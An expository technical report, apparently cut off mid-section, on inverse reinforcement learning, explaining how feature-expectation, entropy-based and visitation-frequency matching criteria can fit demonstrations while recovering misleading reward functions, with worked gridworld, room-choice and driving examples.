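# Matching Criteria in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and How They Can Mislead Reward Inference

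## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to each situation the agent can be in. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the formal problem as recovering a reward function from a policy that was computed from it.

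People use IRL because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights for these factors, which is much harder than showing somebody how to drive.

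IRL has two products that are easy to confuse. One is a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's in the setting where the demonstrations took place. The other is a reward function that can be used in other settings. Abbeel and Ng delivered the first. They guarantee a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's unknown reward, but they state that their algorithm may never recover that reward. Yet they worked with rewards because the field regards the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which is a reason to want the second.

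The second product, the reward itself, is the more ambitious one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, want a reward so that they can generalize a demonstrator's behaviour to new environments or extra constraints. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, also list running the same reward on different hardware and the scientific use of understanding why people act as they do.

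In this report, the demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour supplies the data, called the "expert" in much of the literature. The learner is the algorithm that infers a reward function from that behaviour. The true reward is the reward function that correctly measures how good an outcome is, and the learned reward is the one the learner infers.

### The quantities involved

The standard model of the setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $D$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R(s)$. An IRL problem specifies all of these except the reward function.

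A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state. A history-dependent policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ may also use earlier states and actions. A time-dependent policy may use only the current state and the time step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) allows time-dependent policies when the task has a fixed last step, and assumes a stationary policy when the task goes on forever. Abbeel and Ng also use a mixed policy, which chooses between two stationary policies at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of a run and follows the chosen one to the end. The mixed policy isn't stationary, because its action in a given state depends on that initial choice.

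The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy's return is the average of this over runs:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35, and the weights over all time steps sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher return.

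Most IRL work doesn't give every state its own free reward. It describes each state by a vector of features $\phi(s)$, such as "in the middle lane" or "has just hit another car", and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectation of a policy is then the discounted total of each feature that the policy runs into, on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

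The weights are constants, so they come out of the sum, and $G(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Much of IRL relies on this identity. Given a policy's feature expectation, we can compute the policy's return for any weights without looking at the policy again.

Two finer statistics count visits instead of features. The state visitation frequency is the expected discounted number of visits to a state, and the occupancy measure is the same count for a state together with the action taken there:

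$$d_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s), \qquad \rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

For a stationary policy, $\rho_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. Parr shows how to compute the visit counts forward in time by applying the policy and the transitions to the starting distribution one step at a time, multiplying by $\gamma$ at each step, and adding up the results. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute them with a single matrix inversion. They also multiply by $1-\gamma$, so that the entries sum to one, and start counting after the first move. These conventions vary between papers, so two correct visit counts for the same policy can differ.

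The three statistics can be computed in sequence. Summing the occupancy measure over actions gives the visits, $d_\pi(s) = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)$, and weighting the visits by the features gives the feature expectation, $\mu(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\phi(s)$. Each step can lose information but cannot add it.

### A world of five cells

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, use a world small enough to work through by hand. It has five cells in a row, with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. Each run starts in a cell chosen uniformly at random. At every step the agent must move one cell left or right, and from an end cell it can only move inward. The paper rescales the rewards, which does not affect anything of interest, and leaves the discount factor open; 0.9 is a convenient value.

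The best policy moves right until it reaches cell 5. It cannot stay there, so it then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

A run that starts in cell 3 visits that cell once, at step 0, for a discounted count of 1. It is in cell 4 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a count of $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = 0.9/(1-0.81) = 4.737$. It is in cell 5 at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, for a count of $0.81/(1-0.81) = 4.263$. The counts sum to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the return of the run is $0 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4.737 + 1 \times 4.263 = 6.63$. Averaging the counts and returns over the five possible starts gives the values for the whole policy.

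| Cell | Reward | Expected discounted visits | Reward × visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.200 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.380 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.567 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.311 | 4.31 |
| Total | | 10.000 | 6.20 |

The occupancy measure adds little in this case because the policy never randomises. The pair "cell 4, right" has the full 4.567 and "cell 4, left" has zero. The feature expectation depends on which features the learner uses. If each cell has its own feature, the feature expectation is the column of visits. If the only feature is whether the agent is in cell 3, the feature expectation is the single number 0.542, which is the same for the mirror-image policy that runs left.

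### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Suppose now that the learner sees the right-going policy in full, knows the world perfectly, and lacks only the five rewards. It still can't recover them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the difficulty degeneracy: for any observed policy there is a large set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. They characterised the whole set, and Parr restates their condition. For every action $a$,

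$$(P_a - P_\pi)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \le 0$$

where $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities if the agent always takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the matrix if it follows the observed policy. The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the return from each state under the observed policy. So the condition amounts to this: in no state would taking a different action once, and then going back to the policy, lead anywhere better.

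In the five-cell world, the agent has a choice only in cells 2, 3 and 4, so the condition consists of three inequalities. If the agent goes right from cell 4, it passes through cells 5, 4, 5, 4 and so on. If it goes left once and then resumes the policy, it passes through 3, 4, 5, 4 and so on. The two paths differ only in their first cell, so going right is at least as good exactly when $r_5 \ge r_3$. The same comparison gives $r_4 + 0.9\,r_5 \ge r_2 + 0.9\,r_3$ for cell 3 and $r_3 + 0.9\,r_4 + 0.81\,r_5 \ge r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3$ for cell 2.

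Any five numbers that satisfy these three inequalities are a solution. Zero everywhere is a solution for any policy in any world, because it makes every action equally good. Some nontrivial solutions are also not close to the true reward. For example, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 satisfies all three inequalities strictly, so the right-going policy is the only optimal one, even though cell 1, the worst cell in the true reward, has the same reward as cell 5.

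The learned reward does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. An agent that optimises 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 behaves like the demonstrator and earns the same 6.20. But if the agent can also stand still, the best policy under the true reward is to walk to cell 5 and stay there, which is worth 5.48 from cell 1. Under the learned reward, an agent that starts in cell 1 stays there, for a true return of −10, and an agent that starts in cell 2 walks left to cell 1 and stays. Lazzati and Metelli start from the problem that rewards which fit the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new environment. Amin and colleagues treat it as a question of safety, because unless the true reward has been identified, nobody knows how well an agent will behave when it uses the inferred reward in another task.

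Ng and Russell proposed to break the tie by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Parr's account of the method also includes a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. This yields a definite answer, but the demonstrations are equally compatible with every reward in the set. The selection therefore comes from whoever chose the tie-breaking rule, and it is right only to the extent that true rewards are sparse and sharply separate the observed policy from the alternatives.

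How ambiguous the reward is depends on how the learner assumes the demonstrator chooses actions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the standard example of this ambiguity, a constant reward that fits any optimal behaviour, has led people to believe wrongly that rewards are never identifiable. The example fails in models where the demonstrator also values randomness in its actions. The objection is fair, but the inference then depends on the learner making the right assumption about the demonstrator.

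### From the same behaviour to the same statistic

In practice, a learner has only a finite number of runs from the demonstrator, not the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator often makes mistakes, and the environment has far too many states to tabulate. Requiring the learner's policy to behave identically to the demonstrator's would be infeasible, so most methods choose a statistic of behaviour and require the learner's policy to agree with the demonstrations on it. This requirement is the matching criterion, and any policy that meets it is a matching policy. Gleave and Toyer introduce the feature expectation as one way to make "similar behaviour" precise, and the algorithms that build on it usually produce a reward in the process.

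Because $G(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, two policies with the same feature expectations $\mu$ have the same return under every reward that is a weighted sum of those features. If the true reward is such a sum, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations performs exactly as well as the demonstrator's, even if the learner doesn't know the weights. This result holds only for those features in that environment, and it concerns the policy rather than the inferred reward.

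A match proves much less about the learned reward. The reward 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 is badly wrong about cell 1, yet it passes every test of this kind in the original five cells. Its optimal policy is the demonstrator's policy, so the two agree on features, visits, state-action pairs and anything else that could be counted.

Statistics of behaviour also cannot establish whether the demonstrator was pursuing the reward that the learner is supposed to learn. The three parties involved are the demonstrator, the learner, and whoever later relies on the learned reward. In some of the literature, their interests coincide. Haug and colleagues have a teacher who wants the learner to succeed, and in the setting of Amin and colleagues, the agent works for the same human who demonstrates. Gleave and Toyer mention a case where the interests differ, in which vehicle manufacturers can learn from their customers'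 driving. The customers demonstrate and the manufacturer's algorithm learns, but the people who depend on the result include later passengers and everyone else on the road. A customer in a hurry is pursuing a real reward, but not the one that matters to these other people. A demonstrator who knows that somebody is watching may also have reasons to want the inference to go wrong.

The five-cell example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the learner matches the right-going policy perfectly and, by luck, also recovers the demonstrator's exact rewards. It then hands the result to someone whose rewards are the same numbers in reverse order, so that cell 1 is the best place to be and cell 5 the worst. For that person, the policy has a return of −6.20.

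## Matching feature expectations and deriving a reward

Abbeel and Ng built their method on the coarsest of the three statistics, the feature expectation. The procedure starts with a designer, who chooses the features. The learner then averages them over the demonstrations:

$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t \phi\big(s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of recorded runs, $H$ is the step at which each recording stops, and the subscript $E$ stands for "expert". Stopping early changes the average little because late steps have small discount weights. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the steps after the first 50 carry about half a per cent of the total weight. The learner then searches for a policy whose feature expectation lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's average. This search also produces reward weights, which the learner returns at the end.

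### Why a match secures the return

Suppose that the true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, that every feature lies between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's exact feature expectation. If a policy $\pi$ matches it to within $\epsilon$, then

$$|G(\pi) - G(\pi_E)| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)|$$
$$\le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

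The first line holds because return is a weighted sum of feature expectations. The second holds because the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, and $w^*$ has length at most 1. The learner does not need to know $w^*$ for this bound to hold. Conversely, if two policies differ in even one feature expectation, some choice of weights gives them different returns. A learner that knows nothing about the weights must therefore match every feature expectation to guarantee equal return.

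More than twenty years later, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching as a substitute for recovering the true weights, because the policy performs about as well as the demonstrator's even when the recovered reward is wrong. The textbook and Poupart's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) both require a match from every starting state. Abbeel and Ng match only the average over starting states, so their guarantee also holds only on average. The learner's policy may do worse than the demonstrator from one starting state and make up for it from another.

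The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If this is only approximately true, the guarantee weakens gradually. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by at most $e$ in any state, each policy's return can be off by up to $e/(1-\gamma)$, and the difference between two policies' returns by up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the second bound is 2, in a setting where no return can exceed 10. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters, $e$ can be as large as the reward itself.

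The guarantee also depends on the bound on the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that it holds only if the learner scales the features the way the true reward does. If the learner records a distance in units a hundred times too large, the feature's values shrink by a factor of 100. Its true weight must then be 100 times larger, so a mismatch of $\epsilon$ on that feature can reduce the return by $100\epsilon$. An exact match would avoid the problem, but a learner with a finite number of runs cannot be sure of achieving one.

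How many runs does the learner need? Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

runs are enough, where $k$ is the number of features and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. For five features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives about 21,000 runs. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments needed much less. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the reward depended only on which of 64 regions the agent was in, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few runs. Methods that copied the demonstrator's actions directly needed far more.

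### The projection algorithm

The learner still has to find a matching policy, and there are too many policies to try them all. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm builds a match by mixing policies that are each optimal for some reward. It tracks the mixture of the policies found so far, whose feature expectation is $\bar\mu$.

1. Start with any policy and set $\bar\mu$ to its feature expectation.
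2. Set the reward weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. A feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the blend gets a positive weight, and a feature that the demonstrator collects less of gets a negative one.
3. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$, and compute its feature expectation.
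5. Draw a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectation. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point on this line that is closest to $\mu_E$, and go back to step 2.

In a simple example, an agent chooses one of three rooms at the start of each run and stays there forever. One room is warm, one is quiet, and the third is bare. Warmth and quiet each have a feature that equals 1 in the matching room and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted feature totals (warmth first) are (10, 0) for the warm room, (0, 10) for the quiet room and (0, 0) for the bare room. The demonstrator picks the warm room in 50 per cent of runs, the quiet room in 30 per cent and the bare room in 20 per cent, so $\mu_E = (5, 3)$. The learner starts with the policy that always picks the bare room.

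| Round | Reward weights (warmth, quiet) | Optimal room | Blend afterwards | Distance to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 5.83 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | warm | (5, 0) | 3.00 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | quiet | (3.80, 2.40) | 1.34 |
| 3 | (1.20, 0.60) | warm | (4.64, 2.07) | 0.99 |
| 4 | (0.36, 0.93) | quiet | (4.33, 2.61) | 0.78 |

The blend moves steadily towards the demonstrator, but the weights don't settle. In round 3 warmth has twice the weight of quiet, and in round 4 quiet has 2.6 times the weight of warmth. This happens because each round's weights are the error left over from the round before. Abbeel and Ng nevertheless call this calculation an inverse reinforcement learning step.

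They also give a max-margin version, which picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post that compares the method with its author's own proposal, describes these weights as a classifier that can tell the demonstrator apart from those policies. In other words, the "reward function" encodes how the learner's attempts still differ from the demonstrations, and it encodes nothing once they no longer differ.

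### Why the answer is a mixture

Every policy that step 4 produces is optimal for some set of weights. In the example, the possible feature expectations form a triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), and an optimal policy is at a corner. The demonstrator is inside the triangle, at (5, 3), so the algorithm can reach that point only by averaging corners. It does this with a mixed policy, which draws one policy for each run. After round 4, the mixture chooses the warm room in 43 per cent of runs, the quiet room in 26 per cent and the bare room in 31 per cent.

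Abbeel and Ng compute these shares in a separate optimisation at the end, and show that $k+1$ policies always suffice. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) instead updates the mixture in every round, so it doesn't need the final step. It also identifies the projection algorithm as a case of the conditional gradient method, a standard optimisation technique. The name "projection algorithm" can be confusing, because people value the conditional gradient method for avoiding projection onto the set of achievable feature expectations.

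A mixture can match a demonstrator without ever doing what the demonstrator did. Replace the quiet room with a lukewarm one, where warmth is 0.5 at every step, and let warmth be both the only feature and the true reward. The demonstrator always picks the lukewarm room and gets a return of 5 every time. The learner starts with the bare room, which is worth 0. The demonstrator has more warmth, so the weight on warmth is positive, and the optimal policy for it is the warm room, worth 10. The point closest to 5 on the line from 0 to 10 is 5 itself, so the algorithm stops. It has found a perfect match:

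$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

Half of the learner's runs have a return of 10 and the other half a return of 0, so none has a return of 5. More rounds would not change this, because the lukewarm room is never the single best choice. The warm room beats it if the weight is positive, and the bare room beats it if the weight is negative.

This is harmless under the proof's assumptions, at least for someone who cares only about the average. But the demonstrator may have picked the lukewarm room because it dislikes both heat and cold. The true reward is then not a multiple of warmth, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and on every run the mixture puts the agent in a room the demonstrator dislikes.

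Abbeel and Ng offer another way to finish, in which the designer inspects the policies found and picks one. Their theory partly supports this, since for any true weights within the bound, at least one of the policies does as well as the demonstrator to within $\epsilon$. In the lukewarm example, that policy is the warm room if warmth is good (10 against the demonstrator's 5) and the bare room if warmth is bad (0 against −5). Picking the right one requires some knowledge of the true reward, which the learner lacks.

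### Matching a poor demonstrator, and beating one

The guarantee compares the learner's policy only with the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the bound has two sides, so the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator but "also almost as badly".

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment illustrates this well. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The learner ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. These are the results for the collision feature:

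| Style | Demonstrated | Learner's policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions above all | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.009 |

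The algorithm reproduced all five styles. After the nasty demonstration, the learner's policy hit other cars slightly more often than the human had. This counts as a successful match, even though it would be disastrous for other people on the road, and more data from the same driver would not help them. The experiment had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not report a return. They remark that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory does not guarantee this. The last row is a mild warning against relying on the weights, because that driver was indifferent to collisions, yet the learned collision weight is slightly positive.

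Syed and Schapire show how a learner can beat a poor demonstrator if it knows the sign of each weight, i.e. whether more of a feature is good or bad. The designer flips the bad features, so that more is always better and all the true weights are non-negative. Syed and Schapire also scale the weights to sum to 1. They then set up a zero-sum game. The learner picks a mixed policy $\psi$, an opponent picks the weights, and the learner wants the largest possible improvement over the demonstrator in the worst case:

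$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E)$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative. In a zero-sum game of this kind, the order of play doesn't affect the value, so we can let the opponent choose its weights first. The learner can then respond with the optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well under them as the demonstrator.

In the earlier example of the warm, quiet and bare rooms, the demonstrator's feature expectation is (5, 3). If the learner knows that warmth and quiet are both good, it can choose a mixture that picks the warm room 60 per cent of the time and the quiet room 40 per cent, which has the feature expectation (6, 4). This is 1 higher on both features, so the mixture beats the demonstrator by 1 whatever the true weights are. The improvement comes from dropping the bare room, which the projection algorithm would have kept.

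To find such a mixture, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the optimal policy for them. It then lowers each feature's weight, with larger reductions where the policy does better relative to the demonstrator. It rescales the weights to sum to 1, so features on which the learner lags count for more in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for the projection algorithm.

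They tested both algorithms in their own driving simulator. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible, ignoring collisions, and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm matched this collision rate exactly, while the game version drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. The other demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm matched these figures too, while the game version drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

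The game version drove the same way when it had no demonstrations. So with the bad demonstrator, the good behaviour came from the designer's knowledge of the signs, and the demonstrations seem to have added nothing. The fast demonstrator made the result worse. The opponent could put all the weight on speed, so the learner had to keep up with the demonstrator's speed and accept some collisions.

If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) treats the two methods as versions of one problem that differ in which weights they allow. It also notes that both solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

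### Choosing the most random match

Matching feature expectations does not determine the reward because, as Poupart points out, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations has the same return as the demonstrator under any reward weights. Matching does not determine the policy either, since many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity with a principle from statistics. The entropy of a probability distribution, $-\sum P \log P$, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, since any other would express preferences that the features don't justify. If the environment has no randomness, the solution has a simple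 form:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f(\text{path})$ is the path's feature total, $\theta$ is a vector of weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.72.

The learner finds $\theta$ by making the demonstrations as probable as possible under this formula. The gradient of the log-likelihood turns out to be

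$$\text{demonstrated features} - \text{model features}$$

where the model features are the feature expectation under the current $\theta$. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model, its weight rises. When the gradient reaches zero the two agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the model's behaviour.

The smallest possible case is a single choice between routes A and B, with one feature for each. Suppose the demonstrator takes route A 80 per cent of the time. The model matches this when

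$$\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}} = 0.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_A - \theta_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Gradient steps lead to the same answer. With both weights at zero, the model takes route A half the time, and the gradient is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. A step of size 1 raises the difference between the weights to 0.6, so the model takes route A 65 per cent of the time. The next step raises the difference to 0.91 and the share to 71 per cent. The steps get smaller as the difference approaches 1.39.

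The data determine only the difference between the two weights, since adding the same number to both doesn't change the predicted choices. The difference grows with the demonstrator's consistency. It would be 2.20 if the demonstrator took route A 90 per cent of the time, and 4.60 at 99 per cent. If the demonstrator always takes route A, no finite difference is large enough. Learners deal with this by allowing a small mismatch in feature expectations or by penalising large weights.

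Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path by its types of road and its turns. On trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 75.3 per cent for a margin-based method and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. These results are good evidence that the method predicts routes, but much weaker evidence that the learned reward is the drivers' own, because different rewards can lead to the same routes.

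### Why random dynamics need the causal form

In a road network, an agent that decides to turn left does turn left. In many other environments, actions have partly random outcomes, so the formula for paths needs adjusting. The 2008 paper uses an approximation that multiplies $e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}$ by the probability of the random events along the path. Gleave and Toyer show that this approximation can make the modeled agent risk-seeking.

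For example, suppose an agent can take either a safe road, with a certain return of 3, or a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time, for a return of 5, and otherwise ends in a ditch, for a return of −15. Its average return is −5, so a sensible agent avoids it. The approximation scores each action by summing the exponentiated returns of the paths that begin with it, weighted by their probabilities. The safe road gets $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and the shortcut gets $0.5e^5 + 0.5e^{-15} \approx 74.2$. The model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of 79 per cent, because it treats the lucky outcome almost as if the agent could choose it.

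This also distorts the inferred reward. The ditch contributes practically nothing to the sum, so lowering its reward has no effect on how often the model takes the shortcut. If the demonstrator avoids the shortcut for fear of the ditch, the learner can't account for this by giving the ditch a lower reward. It has to lower the reward of the successful shortcut or raise that of the safe road, and either change is an error.

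Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fix the problem by counting only the randomness that belongs to the agent. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. Future states don't enter into it, because the agent hasn't seen them yet. In Gleave and Toyer's discounted version, the learner solves

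$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty. Each feature gets a multiplier $\theta_i$, and the learner works with the Lagrangian

$$\Lambda(\pi, \theta) = \text{causal entropy}(\pi) + \theta \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)$$

The dual problem is to minimise, over $\theta$, the largest value of $\Lambda$ that any policy can reach. For a fixed $\theta$, finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem with reward $\theta \cdot \phi$ and a bonus for random actions. Working backwards from the last step solves it:

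$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, except that a soft maximum replaces the hard one. The learner then runs the policy forward, computes its feature expectation, and updates the multipliers:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta))$$

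where $\alpha$ is a step size. It repeats the two stages until the features match. The update has the same form as in 2008, and only the model has changed. In the shortcut example, the average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the shortcut gets $e^{-5}$ against $e^3$ for the safe road. The model takes it about once in 3,000 runs, and a worse ditch makes it rarer still.

Ziebart and colleagues prove in the 2010 paper that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens. The worst case is over all demonstrator behaviours that have the observed feature expectation. This is a strong reason to use the policy for predicting actions, but it doesn't show that $\theta$ is what the demonstrator values.

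### What the learned weights measure

The weights are multipliers that enforce the feature match. Gleave and Toyer say that the resemblance to ordinary planning "(somewhat)" justifies reading them as a reward function. The update rule suggests a more literal reading, in which a feature's reward weight rises when the demonstrator collects more of that feature than the model predicts and falls when the demonstrator collects less.

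This differs from rewarding whatever is frequent. In the five-cell world from the introduction, the demonstrator goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. If each cell has its own feature and all weights start at zero, the model initially moves almost at random, with some preference for the middle, where it has more choices left. From cell 2, for example, it moves toward the middle 65 per cent of the time.

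| Cell | True reward | Demonstrated visits | Model visits | First update, in units of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.200 | 0.977 | −0.78 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.380 | 2.474 | −2.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.542 | 3.099 | −2.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.567 | 2.474 | +2.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.311 | 0.977 | +3.33 |

Comparing the demonstrator's visits with the model's puts the right-hand cells in the correct order. Cell 5 gains more reward than cell 4, even though the demonstrator visits it less, because the model predicted few visits there. The order on the left is reversed. Cell 1 is the worst cell but loses the least reward, because the model already predicts few visits there, which leaves the demonstrator little opportunity to show that it avoids the cell. Later updates change these numbers, but only to make the model's visits match the demonstrator's.

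The same caution applies when the demonstrator chooses route A 80 per cent of the time. The model treats this frequency as a preference for A of 1.39 units of reward, with some random error in the choices. The learner would infer the same difference if roadworks closed route B four days in five and the demonstrator preferred B whenever it was open, or if the demonstrator knew that somebody was recording the trips and wanted route A to look attractive.

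How much this matters depends on how the weights are turned into a policy. Poupart lists two ways: use the stochastic policy that the model defines, or optimise the learned reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Only the model's own policy matches the demonstrations, so the guarantee applies only to it.

Optimising a learned cost can produce better behaviour than the demonstrations. In a test from the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues took a controller designed to keep a simulated helicopter hovering, added noise to its actions, and used five short runs as demonstrations. Under the true cost, the optimal controller for the learned cost was at least as good as the noisy demonstrations, and often better. The conditions were favourable, though, because the demonstrator's errors were random noise around a sound aim and the true cost had the quadratic form that the learner assumed.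 Ziebart and colleagues say that for costs of that form, the optimal controller never does worse than the demonstrations.

The three rooms have no such assurance. To match choices of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the maximum entropy model needs a weight of 0.092 on warmth and 0.041 on quiet. Suppose the true reward depends only on quiet, with a weight of 1, and the demonstrator chose badly. The matching policy then has the same return as the demonstrator, 3, as the guarantee requires. An agent that optimises the learned reward always chooses the warm room and gets a return of 0.

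## Matching visitation frequencies

In the example of the lukewarm room, the learner matched the demonstrator's warmth exactly but never entered the demonstrator's room. More features would have exposed the difference. The most detailed set has one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. The discounted total of such a feature is how often the pair occurs, with later occurrences discounted, so the feature expectation becomes the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$. Under this criterion the two no longer match, because the demonstrator makes 10 discounted visits to the lukewarm room, while the learner's mixture makes 5 to the warm room and 5 to the bare one.

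With these features, every reward function of state and action is a weighted sum, because the weight on each pair can be the reward for that pair. Writing $\rho_E$ for the demonstrator's occupancy measure, we get

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$
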